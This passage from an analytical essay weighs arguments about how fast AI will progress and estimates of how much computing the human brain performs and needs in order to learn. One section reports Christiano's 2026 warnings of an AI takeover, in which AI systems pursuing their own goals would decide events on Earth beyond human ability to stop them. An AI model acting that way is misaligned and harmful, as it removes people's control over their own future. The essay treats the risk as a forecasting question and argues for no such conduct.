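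Christiano and Yudkowsky later recorded their odds that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky about twice as much on this kind of question. That is a modest shift, and the bet was about how fast AI would improve, not whether it would improve suddenly.

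The AI industry has developed since 2021 as Christiano expected. Language models were useful long before they were very capable, they earned money at each stage, and the money paid for larger ones. Yudkowsky had allowed for that. He worried that a strange prototype could emerge outside the main areas of investment, and the success of language models can't rule that out.

### Naming the bottleneck

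In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes asks the gradualists what would hold progress back. Christiano's followers can say of any easy source of ability, such as a bigger network, faster chips or more copies, that developers will have used it up before AI reaches human level, to make up for weaknesses elsewhere. But they can't say this about everything, so their view requires an obstacle that lets the new kind of AI do impressive things yet keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Byrnes can't see what that would be. He adds that if researchers did get stuck, they could look for the missing tricks in some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

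His readers offered candidates, and one suggested computing efficiency. The first working version of a brain-like algorithm might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain uses while growing up. Someone would still run it on a huge cluster, where it would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

The arithmetic is at least plausible. If a brain does 3 × 10²³ FLOP while growing up, a thousand times that is 3 × 10²⁶, about a third of Astra's training run. Closing that thousandfold gap would take three years if efficiency improved tenfold a year, and a little over six if it improved threefold a year. Byrnes doesn't accept those rates. In a July 2026 note, he says the long run of past gains, to the extent it is real, came from features of language models that a brain-like AI would not share, particularly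 their reliance on data and computing.

Another reader thought the brain's algorithm might combine about twenty separate innovations. Evolution works in small steps, the reader argued, so each innovation must have been useful by itself, and researchers who had found only some of them would have an AGI that was ruinously expensive or no better than an unskilled worker. A third reader objected that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies the parts of a modern one in no particular order may have nothing that works until the last part is in place. The objection seems right, and it weakens the evolutionary argument a good deal, because researchers copying the brain needn't follow evolution's order.

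Byrnes is right that "a weaker version comes first" doesn't specify how long before. As Yudkowsky also pointed out, it could be five days or five years. Estimating the time requires identifying a particular bottleneck. Davidson names effective compute, which is a good answer for language models, but it can't persuade Byrnes, who thinks AGI will come from an algorithm that isn't on Davidson's curve. Inefficiency is the most plausible constraint anyone has suggested on how fast such an algorithm would advance, but nobody knows how inefficient the first version would be. If it used ten times as much computing as necessary, rather than a thousand times, tenfold yearly efficiency gains would remove that constraint in a year.

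### Gradual progress can still be fast and dangerous

Alexander reports that Christiano gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Christiano never thought that a gradual takeoff would necessarily be safe, and his warnings became much more urgent in 2026. That September, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longtime believer in a relatively gradual takeoff who now saw a meaningful risk of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term.

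In a series of lectures in Toronto in November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military. He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), and wanted AI companies to stop work on algorithms at once.

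This is quite consistent with the 2018 essay. Christiano expects AI itself to speed up progress, as Nichols (2026) notes in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each one after it takes half as long as the last, even an endless series of doublings fits within two years. People would see weaker systems before dangerous ones, but they might have only months to respond.

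### Many tools and much content

The economist Robin Hanson has a different reason for expecting no jump. He debated Yudkowsky on their shared blog in 2008, and they and colleagues later collected the exchange in a book. The book opens with two posts by Hanson about UberTool, an imaginary company that asks for investment because it has found a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to work in private until its tools are far ahead of everyone else's, and then take over one industry after another.

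Most investors would laugh at UberTool, and Hanson thought they should be equally wary of the same claim about an AI. He compared UberTool with Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s used its own computer tools to build better ones. Engelbart's group produced the mouse and some of the first hypertext, and it was decades ahead of its time, but it did not outgrow the rest of the world. Other people took up its ideas, and most of the improvement happened elsewhere. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never improved Engelbart's brain, whereas an AI could improve the intelligence it uses to make improvements.

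The example rests on Hanson's view that "intelligence" mostly sums up how well a system does a great many things, much as "productivity" sums up an economy. A country gets richer through better seeds, ports, contracts and machine tools, and nobody expects it to find the secret of productivity and become rich in a week. He thinks minds improve in the same way, by gathering many tools and a large stock of content, meaning knowledge about particular things. If so, no project can get far ahead by itself. A team that builds one excellent part does better by selling it and buying the others than by trying to make them all.

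He adds that innovation is rarely "lumpy", with most of its value coming from many small improvements rather than a few huge ones. He sees no sign that software is an exception. In 2018 he based his argument on citation counts. Once adjusted for the size of each field, these are spread among papers in much the same way across very different subjects, so AI research does not look unusually lumpy. Citations are a rough guide, however, because they measure attention more than effect. Every field, including AI, also has a few papers with vastly more citations than the rest.

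Hanson also expects fast change. He expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, computer copies of particular human brains, and thought an economy run by them might double every month or so. But he rejects the idea that a single machine or team would get far ahead of everyone else.

One forecast he drew from this outlook has failed badly. Around 2012 he asked AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way, so he inferred that AGI was two to four centuries off. That would have been a fair estimate if people had to keep building each ability separately at the old pace. They didn't have to, which counts against his picture of how the parts get made but doesn't show that progress came in a single large step.

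### Doubts about a general faculty

Others had reached a similar view of the mind from computer science and psychology. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that intelligence comes from many simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself. He wrote that "there is no trick" that makes people intelligent.

Part of his evidence came from his work with Seymour Papert in the late 1960s, when they tried to get a computer with a camera and a mechanical hand to build with children's blocks. It took years, because finding a block, grasping it and putting it down each raised its own problems, and no one method solved them all. Everyday abilities like these proved harder to program than puzzles that adults find difficult. Minsky concluded that a mind needs many methods and ways of switching between them when one fails.

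The psychologist Steven Pinker argued from evolution in *How the Mind Works* (1997). The heart and the eye look different because they do different jobs, and he expected the mind's organs for recognising faces, learning words and judging other people's motives to differ for the same reason. A learner also has to assume something in advance, because any set of experiences fits endlessly many conclusions. Pinker thought natural selection had built in different assumptions for different problems. In earlier work he had pointed to children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, who may speak fluently despite a low IQ, and to children of normal intelligence who struggle with grammar. Later studies found that language and general intelligence were less separate than they first appeared.

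In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker went further and called the idea of general intelligence in a machine meaningless. He meant that nobody had described a mechanism that could solve every problem, though he did not deny that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Aaronson answered that AI doesn't need such a mechanism, because a copy of Albert Einstein's mind running thousands of times faster than the original would be enough to worry about.

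Pinker's argument proves that a learner needs some assumptions, but not that it needs many, or different ones for each subject. We would expect an adult brain to be specialised whether it consists of evolved organs or is a general learner that has spent twenty years on particular tasks.

A mind of many parts could also appear suddenly. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky sketched a case in which chimpanzees already have perception, a store of concepts and several kinds of memory, and adding the ability to reflect on them produces a human mind. If the parts depend on one another, the rest may start working only when the last is added, as in the copied steam engine. Having many parts leads to gradual progress only if each is useful without the others. That is often true of software, but nobody has shown that it is true of minds.

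### What general learners have replaced

The strongest evidence against Hanson, Minsky and Pinker has come from AI. In 2016 Google replaced its translation system, which relied on many separately designed components, with a neural network. The engineer Jeff Dean said that about 500 lines of code had replaced 500,000. AlphaZero then mastered three board games with a single learning method, whereas earlier programs had relied on decades of human advice about each game. Cyc, a project that began in 1984, tried to give computers common sense by having people enter facts and rules by hand, eventually many millions of them. Language models, which learn from text, now handle everyday questions far better. In the 2021 debate Yudkowsky said that the generality of GPT-3 had already refuted Hanson's expectation that abilities would come one subject at a time.

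Sometimes the replacement was only partial. Stockfish, for years the strongest chess program, adopted a small neural network in 2020 but kept its hand-written search. Google's 500 lines also leave out TensorFlow, the very large software library they call. Several lines of code may be enough to specify a network, but they don't include what it has to learn about French.

Hanson could cite that last point as strong support for his view. People still supplied most of the content he said was necessary, though it is now in the training data and, after training, in the weights instead of in the program. A translation network needs a very large number of sentences that humans have already translated, and a language model learns from a large part of everything people have written. Where such records are missing, developers have to commission examples or build practice tasks, which is much like constructing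 intelligence part by part.

This answer supports half of Hanson's position, that an able mind needs a great deal of content. It also gives reason to doubt that an algorithm without content would be impressive at first. But Hanson also needs content to accumulate slowly, through the work of many people, and much of it already exists. One learning algorithm can absorb text that took millions of people centuries to write, and a better algorithm could learn more from all of it at once, in every subject. The number of parts therefore no longer makes a sudden jump much less likely. Hanson's case now depends on his other claim, that improvements to the learning algorithm itself will be small and numerous.

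## How much computing the human brain does

The human brain is the only undisputed example of general intelligence. If we knew how much computing it does, we would know an amount that is enough to run a mind at human speed, though less might also be enough. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares this to planning a bridge when the only other bridge across the river is an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

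Measuring the brain's computing in floating-point operations means estimating how many a computer would need to do the same job. We can't count them directly, because the brain doesn't perform any.

Joseph Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, wrote his study for Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He used four methods of estimation and concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to do everything a brain can do. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. If he is right, a single H100 can probably do the arithmetic for a human-level mind. He warned that the software could be extremely hard to create, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

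### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate of what it would take to model the brain's own mechanism. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron's output fibre to junctions called synapses, where it makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. The simplest estimate multiplies three numbers:

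FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith's low and high values give:

- Low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- High: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The number of synapses is uncertain because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. The spike rate is lower than people used to think. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates assumed an average of 10 or even 100. But spikes use a lot of energy, and in 2003 Peter Lennie calculated from the energy supply of the cortex that its neurons fire about 0.16 times a second on average. A rate of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

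One FLOP per spike is enough for the textbook picture, in which a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP to model how this effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Allowing 100 FLOP per spike covers that and leaves some room for anything else that matters.

A model of the brain must also compute whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith estimates this separately, because the model may have to update every neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, even when no spikes arrive. Simple models need between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron. For 100 billion neurons, that is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same range as before. He guesses that learning fits within this range too, since many of the changes involved are slow, but he considers learning one of the largest uncertainties.

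Neurons also signal by releasing small proteins that drift through the surrounding fluid, and some glia, the brain's other main type of cell, respond to nearby synapses. Carlsmith doubts that either adds much to the brain's total computing. The proteins travel slowly and affect whole groups of cells, and a neuron may fire several hundred times before it releases one packet of them. There are about as many glia as neurons, but by one estimate a glial cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

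These estimates depend on how much detail a model of the brain needs, which nobody knows. The most striking evidence that it needs a lot came in 2020, when David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed computer simulation of one cortical neuron would fire. The network needed seven layers and about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, 100 billion neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

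Carlsmith doesn't treat this as strong evidence, because a smaller network might have done as well, and because something can be hard to predict without computing very much. For example, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't perform the computations that a supercomputer can.

He also reports an argument from Dario Amodei, who advised on the project, that the tree shape of dendrites limits how much computation they add. Dendrites are the branching fibres on which a neuron receives its inputs, and they can process signals before passing them on. Suppose a neuron sums 1,000 inputs and then applies a function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each sum 100 inputs and apply the function before the neuron sums their results and applies it again, the total is 1,120, only 11% more. The argument works when a model updates every input at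 every step. In a model that reduces computation by counting only spikes, updating hundreds of branches every millisecond could multiply the total by 100 or more.

Counting parts can also give an answer that is far too high. Carlsmith imagines applying the method to Nvidia's V100 chip without knowing how it works. The chip has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at 10⁹ clock cycles a second, so a budget of one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. The brain may have similar redundancy. The activity of a group of several thousand neighbouring neurons seems to vary in only about ten independent ways.

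Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower estimate more persuasive than those for a higher one. The chip example is a good warning, but it may exaggerate the problem, because engineers deliberately keep the details of a transistor from affecting the arithmetic, and there was no selection pressure to do the same with neurons.

### Comparing parts of the brain with machines

Another method avoids the question of detail by measuring how much computing a machine uses to do the same job as part of the brain, then scaling up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He estimated that matching the retina at detecting edges and motion takes 10⁹ calculations a second, and that the whole brain therefore needs about 10¹⁴.

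Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is very loose. According to Carlsmith's summary of his work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), the brain is between 1,000 and a million times the size of a retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use. With Moravec's figure for the retina, that gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. The retina also does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its signals use very roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ for the brain, but nobody has shown that the retina's work requires networks that large.

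Carlsmith applies the same method to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The network isn't as good as a person, so Carlsmith multiplies by 100 to get 10¹² FLOP/s. He then supposes that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex, which has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. If so, 10¹² FLOP/s is enough to match 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, and the whole brain needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

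Other guesses give answers from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith calls the ones he used "very made-up". The result's large overlap with the spike count is still mildly reassuring, because a mistake about synapses or firing rates wouldn't affect this result. Eric Drexler compared several narrow AI systems with the brain regions that do similar work and also concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic capacity.

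### Energy and communication

The energy needed to erase information may set an upper limit on the brain's computing. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP erases eight bits, an ideal computer with the same power supply could perform about 10²¹ FLOP/s. If it multiplied numbers the way present chips do, it could perform only about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

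This ceiling isn't a strict limit on the computing needed to match a brain, because the brain's operations needn't resemble FLOPs and a machine can in theory compute while erasing hardly any bits. Carlsmith still thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the ceiling, and several of his experts were confident that it is far lower. One reason is that the brain spends a lot of energy on things other than computing. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, points out that a nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length just to move a signal from one end to the other. A typical spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit, and Byrnes doubts that it does nearly that much computing.

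Energy is also a poor guide to what a machine would cost. If a chip needed 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts to do the same work, it would use 20 kilowatts, and its electricity would cost $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

Carlsmith's last method estimates the brain's computing from how quickly it moves information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* treats each spike that crosses a synapse as one step through a network, and puts the brain at 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps a second. The supercomputers it compares with the brain perform 500 to 600 FLOP per step, so a brain with the same ratio would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano made a looser comparison and judged that a V100 GPU communicates at least as well as a brain, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The two answers differ at least a hundredfold, and there is no strong reason to think that brains balance computing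 and communication as these machines do. Carlsmith did not check either estimate and gives the method little weight.

### Why other estimates differ so much

AI Impacts found published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Some of the high ones come from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of how to emulate a brain. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) also argues for a high figure. Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ is more than enough, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that a computer from the 1980s might be enough.

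| Estimate | FLOP/s | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 286 chip | about 10⁶ simple instructions | A superintelligence writes the program |
| Yudkowsky, 1995 home computer | about 10⁸ simple instructions | People spend centuries improving the program |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | The retina only detects edges and motion |
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ at most | Spikes are rare and each needs one FLOP or less |
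| Carlsmith, mechanism | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Each spike needs 1 to 100 FLOP |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10¹⁸ | A copy must include each neuron's spikes and connections |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10²² | A copy must include electrical activity within each neuron |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10²⁵ | A copy must include the cell's chemistry |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | Neurons are 1,000 times as complex as simple models and compute 100 times a second |

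Sandberg and Bostrom instead asked how much computing it would take to copy a brain without understanding it. Such a copy has to include any detail that might matter, and the computing required rises steeply with the level of detail. They estimated that simulating a brain at the level of single molecules would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s. Someone who understood what the brain was computing could leave out most of this detail.

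Byrnes illustrates the difference with the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 whose processor generally ran at 3 megahertz. In 2011, a programmer who wanted to reproduce the console perfectly struggled to run the emulation at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, 1,000 times faster than the original. Yet 25-megahertz PCs had run the same games well in the 1990s, with a few patches and some wrong pixels.

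#### Two corrections upwards

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the brain's computing and think Carlsmith's preferred numbers are much too low. They add a factor of about 1,000 for the complexity of real neurons, citing Beniaguev's network. They also argue that a synapse would not need its hundreds of proteins if it only stored a single number. They add another factor of 100 because a neuron computes whenever it might fire, not only when it does.

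Carlsmith had already partly accounted for the second correction. His budget for firing decisions assumes that every neuron is updated between 100 and 10,000 times a second. The argument from proteins is also weaker than it looks, since a living cell needs a lot of machinery just to keep a connection at the right strength for years. That leaves Beniaguev's network as their main evidence.

If they were right, and a human-level AI needed as much computing as a brain, running one on 2023 hardware would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. But they don't insist that it does. They think there is an 80% chance that the requirement is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction, and the bottom of that range is about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

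#### The gaming GPU

Byrnes adjusts Carlsmith's numbers in the opposite direction. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, a rate nearer 0.1 spikes a second than 1, and one FLOP per spike, which brings the total to 10¹⁴ or less. He then suggests dividing by something like 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm would write it directly for a computer chip instead of simulating neurons. He admits he has no justification for the figure of 100.

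The gaming GPU he has in mind is Nvidia's RTX 4090, which performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one of them could run a human-level AI at human speed, meaning an AI as good at science as John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century. His estimate allowed about three years of improvement after the method became widely known, so the first version could need far more computing. At the time, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, several thousand times the GPU's speed, even though that forecast was for a system that had to meet a much lower standard.

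His greatest worry about the estimate is that researchers will miss some important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with more computing. This is a serious problem for forecasts based on brain estimates, because people may build AGI with a method that needs much more computing than the brain does, even if the brain shows that a more efficient method exists.

#### The 286

Yudkowsky gave the lowest estimate of the computing needed, saying that a superintelligence could "probably do human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", an Intel chip from 1982. He thought that human programmers might get it to run on a home computer from 1995 after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work. These claims are about the least computing that could ever be enough, so they don't conflict with any estimate of how much computing the brain does. Byrnes could not find a written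 argument for them.

One objection to running AGI on a 286 is that the chip is too slow to process video. At 300,000 pixels a frame and ten frames a second, it would have to process 3 million pixels a second, and it couldn't do even a few operations on each. A 286 therefore can't match everything a brain does, but it might still run AGI in the sense of a system that can do intellectual work, since blind people can do science and run companies.

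Memory is a bigger problem. A 286 can use at most 16 megabytes, which is enough for the plain text of about thirty novels. Byrnes suspects that nobody could fit enough knowledge of the world into that space, and the chip is probably too slow to work things out from scratch each time. A typical home computer in 1995 had no more memory than this, but its disk could hold several hundred megabytes.

### Storing knowledge and fetching it

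The same problem arises with modern hardware. A mind has to store what it knows and fetch it quickly enough to use, but FLOP/s doesn't measure memory capacity or access speed.

Byrnes estimated in 2023 that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes. He assumed that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would fit into 100 gigabytes and still contain 100 times as much knowledge of things like vocabulary, celebrities and insects as any person has. A person's store of such knowledge would then take up about one gigabyte. He thinks it occupies at least a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold at most about 10 gigabytes. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 gigabytes.

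This is a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which seems very wasteful, but Byrnes answers that synapses compute as well as store information. For example, each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges for itself, whereas a program can store the method once and use it everywhere.

In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek, the best-known case, had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Even compressed, those books would fill about three gigabytes, and Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress.

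Byrnes says the correction hardly affects his conclusion, but it does make it less clear that a gaming PC would be enough. An RTX 4090 graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read 1,000 gigabytes a second. It could read through 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second, but 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit in its memory. He can reply that people aren't using most of what they know at any moment, which is why they often need reminding of things they remember. A program might therefore keep most of its knowledge in slower storage and fetch it when needed.

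Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, thinks memory would limit a GPU much more severely. By his figures, a GPU from around 2022 could perform up to 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second but fetch only 10¹² bytes from memory. To run at full speed, it has to use each byte about a thousand times. The brain doesn't have this problem, because a synapse stores its strength where it is used. A program that had to fetch one byte for each of 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses every second would need a hundred RTX 4090s, even though one could do the arithmetic. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would fill the memory of more than a thousand H100s. Cannell estimates that training an AGI would take about a thousand GPUs because of memory limits.

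Byrnes answers that the memory could be compressed. Cannell objects that compressed knowledge takes more computing to use, so saving memory would raise the FLOP/s needed. Byrnes doubts this because the brain's spread-out storage doesn't seem to save it any computing. GPT-3 uses roughly 10¹² FLOP to process one token (a word or part of a word) and learn from it. If a tenth of the cortex does similar work at 10¹³ FLOP/s, and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the brain uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought, about three times what GPT-3 uses per token. Byrnes calculated a ratio of ten, but his figure for GPT-3, 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, leaves out the learning. Slightly different guesses could easily eliminate a threefold difference.

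The comparison is fair only if one token is equivalent to about one thought. That may be roughly true of casual speech, but later models often use thousands of tokens to solve a hard problem. Byrnes lowered his odds slightly after hearing from Cannell.

Byrnes and Cannell disagree about whether a machine needs all the brain's storage capacity or only the useful knowledge in it. Networks generally learn better when they are larger than they need to be, and developers can often shrink them after training. So Byrnes may well be right that a finished mind would be compact, while Cannell is right that creating one takes much more memory.

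The memory limit also affects a small team most, because a team running a single mind can't share each fetch of a weight from memory among many requests. A company serving many users at once can fetch each weight and apply it to all their requests together, which keeps its chips busy.

### What has changed since 2024

The case for very high estimates has weakened. In 2024 Aaron Spieler and colleagues published a new model of the simulated neuron that Beniaguev's team had studied. It matches the neuron's behaviour with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, while the earlier network had millions. At two FLOP per number every millisecond, it needs about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, a thousandth of what the earlier network needed. For 100 billion neurons, that makes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Most neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, and they seem unlikely to need such an elaborate model. Applying it only to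 the roughly 20 billion neurons in the cortex gives 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, not far above Carlsmith's range.

This removes much of the support for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 10²⁰ to 10²¹. The real requirement could still be that high if living neurons do something important that the simulated one leaves out. Current measurements aren't good enough to rule this out.

Maps of the brain's wiring, called connectomes, also support modest estimates. In May 2024 researchers from Harvard and Google published a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which contained about 150 million synapses. The whole cortex is roughly half a million cubic millimetres, so at the same density it would have about 7.5 × 10¹³ synapses. The sample came from a single patient, but this estimate is closer to Byrnes's 10¹⁴ than to the 10¹⁵ at the top of Carlsmith's range.

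In October 2024 a large collaboration published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model by giving every neuron the same very simple rule for when to fire. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which ones the fly needs in order to start feeding. Rules of this kind take about 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain. This is only weak support for Carlsmith's figure, because a fly's feeding reflex is much simpler than human thought and the model doesn't learn. But it shows that a correct wiring diagram can make up for a crude model of the neuron.

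The best new evidence comes from AI systems that do intellectual work. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Generating 50 tokens a second, more than ten times the speed of speech, takes about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s at two FLOP per weight used.

The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but we can estimate them roughly from the compute used in training. According to the 2022 study of scaling laws, a fixed amount of training compute is best used by training a model on about 20 tokens of text per weight. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so a model with N weights needs 6 × N × 20N, or 120N² FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's 10²⁷ FLOP would then suit a model with about 3 trillion weights. Running that model at 50 tokens a second would take 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The true figure is probably lower, because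 developers tend to train smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to run.

If Astra is the onset of AGI, as OpenAI says, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to run one, and we can conclude this without any argument about synapses. People who deny that language models are AGI won't accept this. Byrnes in particular would say that a real AGI must keep learning as it works, which these models mostly don't do. With present methods, learning from a token takes about three times as much computing as just processing it, so even constant learning would only bring the figure to about 10¹⁵, though the model might not learn as well as a person does.

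The new models support Cannell's point about memory. DeepSeek-V3's weights occupy 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so holding them would take 28 RTX 4090s. The arithmetic needed to run the model at 50 tokens a second would use less than a twentieth of one card's computing capacity.

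## How much computing it takes to learn

A brain does only so much computing between birth and adulthood, and that total is a natural first guess at AGI's training compute. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, works it out from Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed and from the billion seconds, or about 32 years, that an intelligent person takes to reach peak productivity:

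10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This estimate is called the lifetime anchor. One H100 runs at about the same speed as the brain, so it would also need 32 years, but a thousand of them could finish in 12 days. At the estimated 2025 price of $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the 32 years of computation would cost under $700,000.

AI companies passed this anchor years ago. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2022, according to Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra took nearly a thousand times the anchor. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one site could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times in a month. Twenty runs would use as much computation as 400 upbringings, or about one upbringing every two hours. If the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range based on its mechanism, the anchor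 rises to 10²⁶ FLOP, which Astra also exceeded.

Yet none of these runs has produced a machine that learns from as little experience as a person does. This doesn't surprise people who expect a simple core. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, points out that an algorithm must be discovered before anyone can run it, so he takes passing the anchor to mean only that the hardware already exists. He thought it plausible (a chance of more than 25%) that training would cost under $10 million once researchers understood the brain's algorithm.

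People who think computing determines the pace of progress conclude that current methods need more computing than a brain does to learn the same things. They can add that the models became more useful at every step past the anchor. Those who think intelligence has many parts would say that the calculation leaves out most of what matters, since a baby inherits a brain that evolution has shaped and grows up among people who teach it.

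The evidence rules out the idea that any reasonable learning method will reach human level once it gets a human lifetime's worth of computing. It is much weaker evidence about whether an undiscovered algorithm could do so. But experiments on this scale get cheaper every year, and each year that they fail to find such an algorithm makes it a little less likely that one is easy to find.

### Cotra's six anchors

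In her report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra said the lifetime anchor was probably too low. She estimated how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition differs somewhat from AGI because it is based on impact. She assumed that developers would use the algorithms of 2020, with a few years of work to adapt them, and compared six methods of estimation.

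| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as growing up, with an upward adjustment | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network that does ten times as much computing as a brain gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The network has as many weights as the genome has bytes, and feedback takes years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
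| Medium horizon | As for the short horizon, but feedback takes hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for the short horizon, but feedback takes months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computing as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes more than any anchor predicts | none given | 10% |

Three of the anchors differ only in their horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. A network that predicts the next word finds out almost at once. One that runs a company might need years of results. Cotra multiplies three quantities:

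training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

She assumes the network uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expects human designs to be less efficient than evolved ones. Such a network would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights. She estimates the number of data points as roughly 1,700 times the number of weights raised to the power 0.8, which gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴. If the network runs for a year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, on each data point, training takes about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Her median is lower, at 10³⁸, because she also let every input vary over a wide range.

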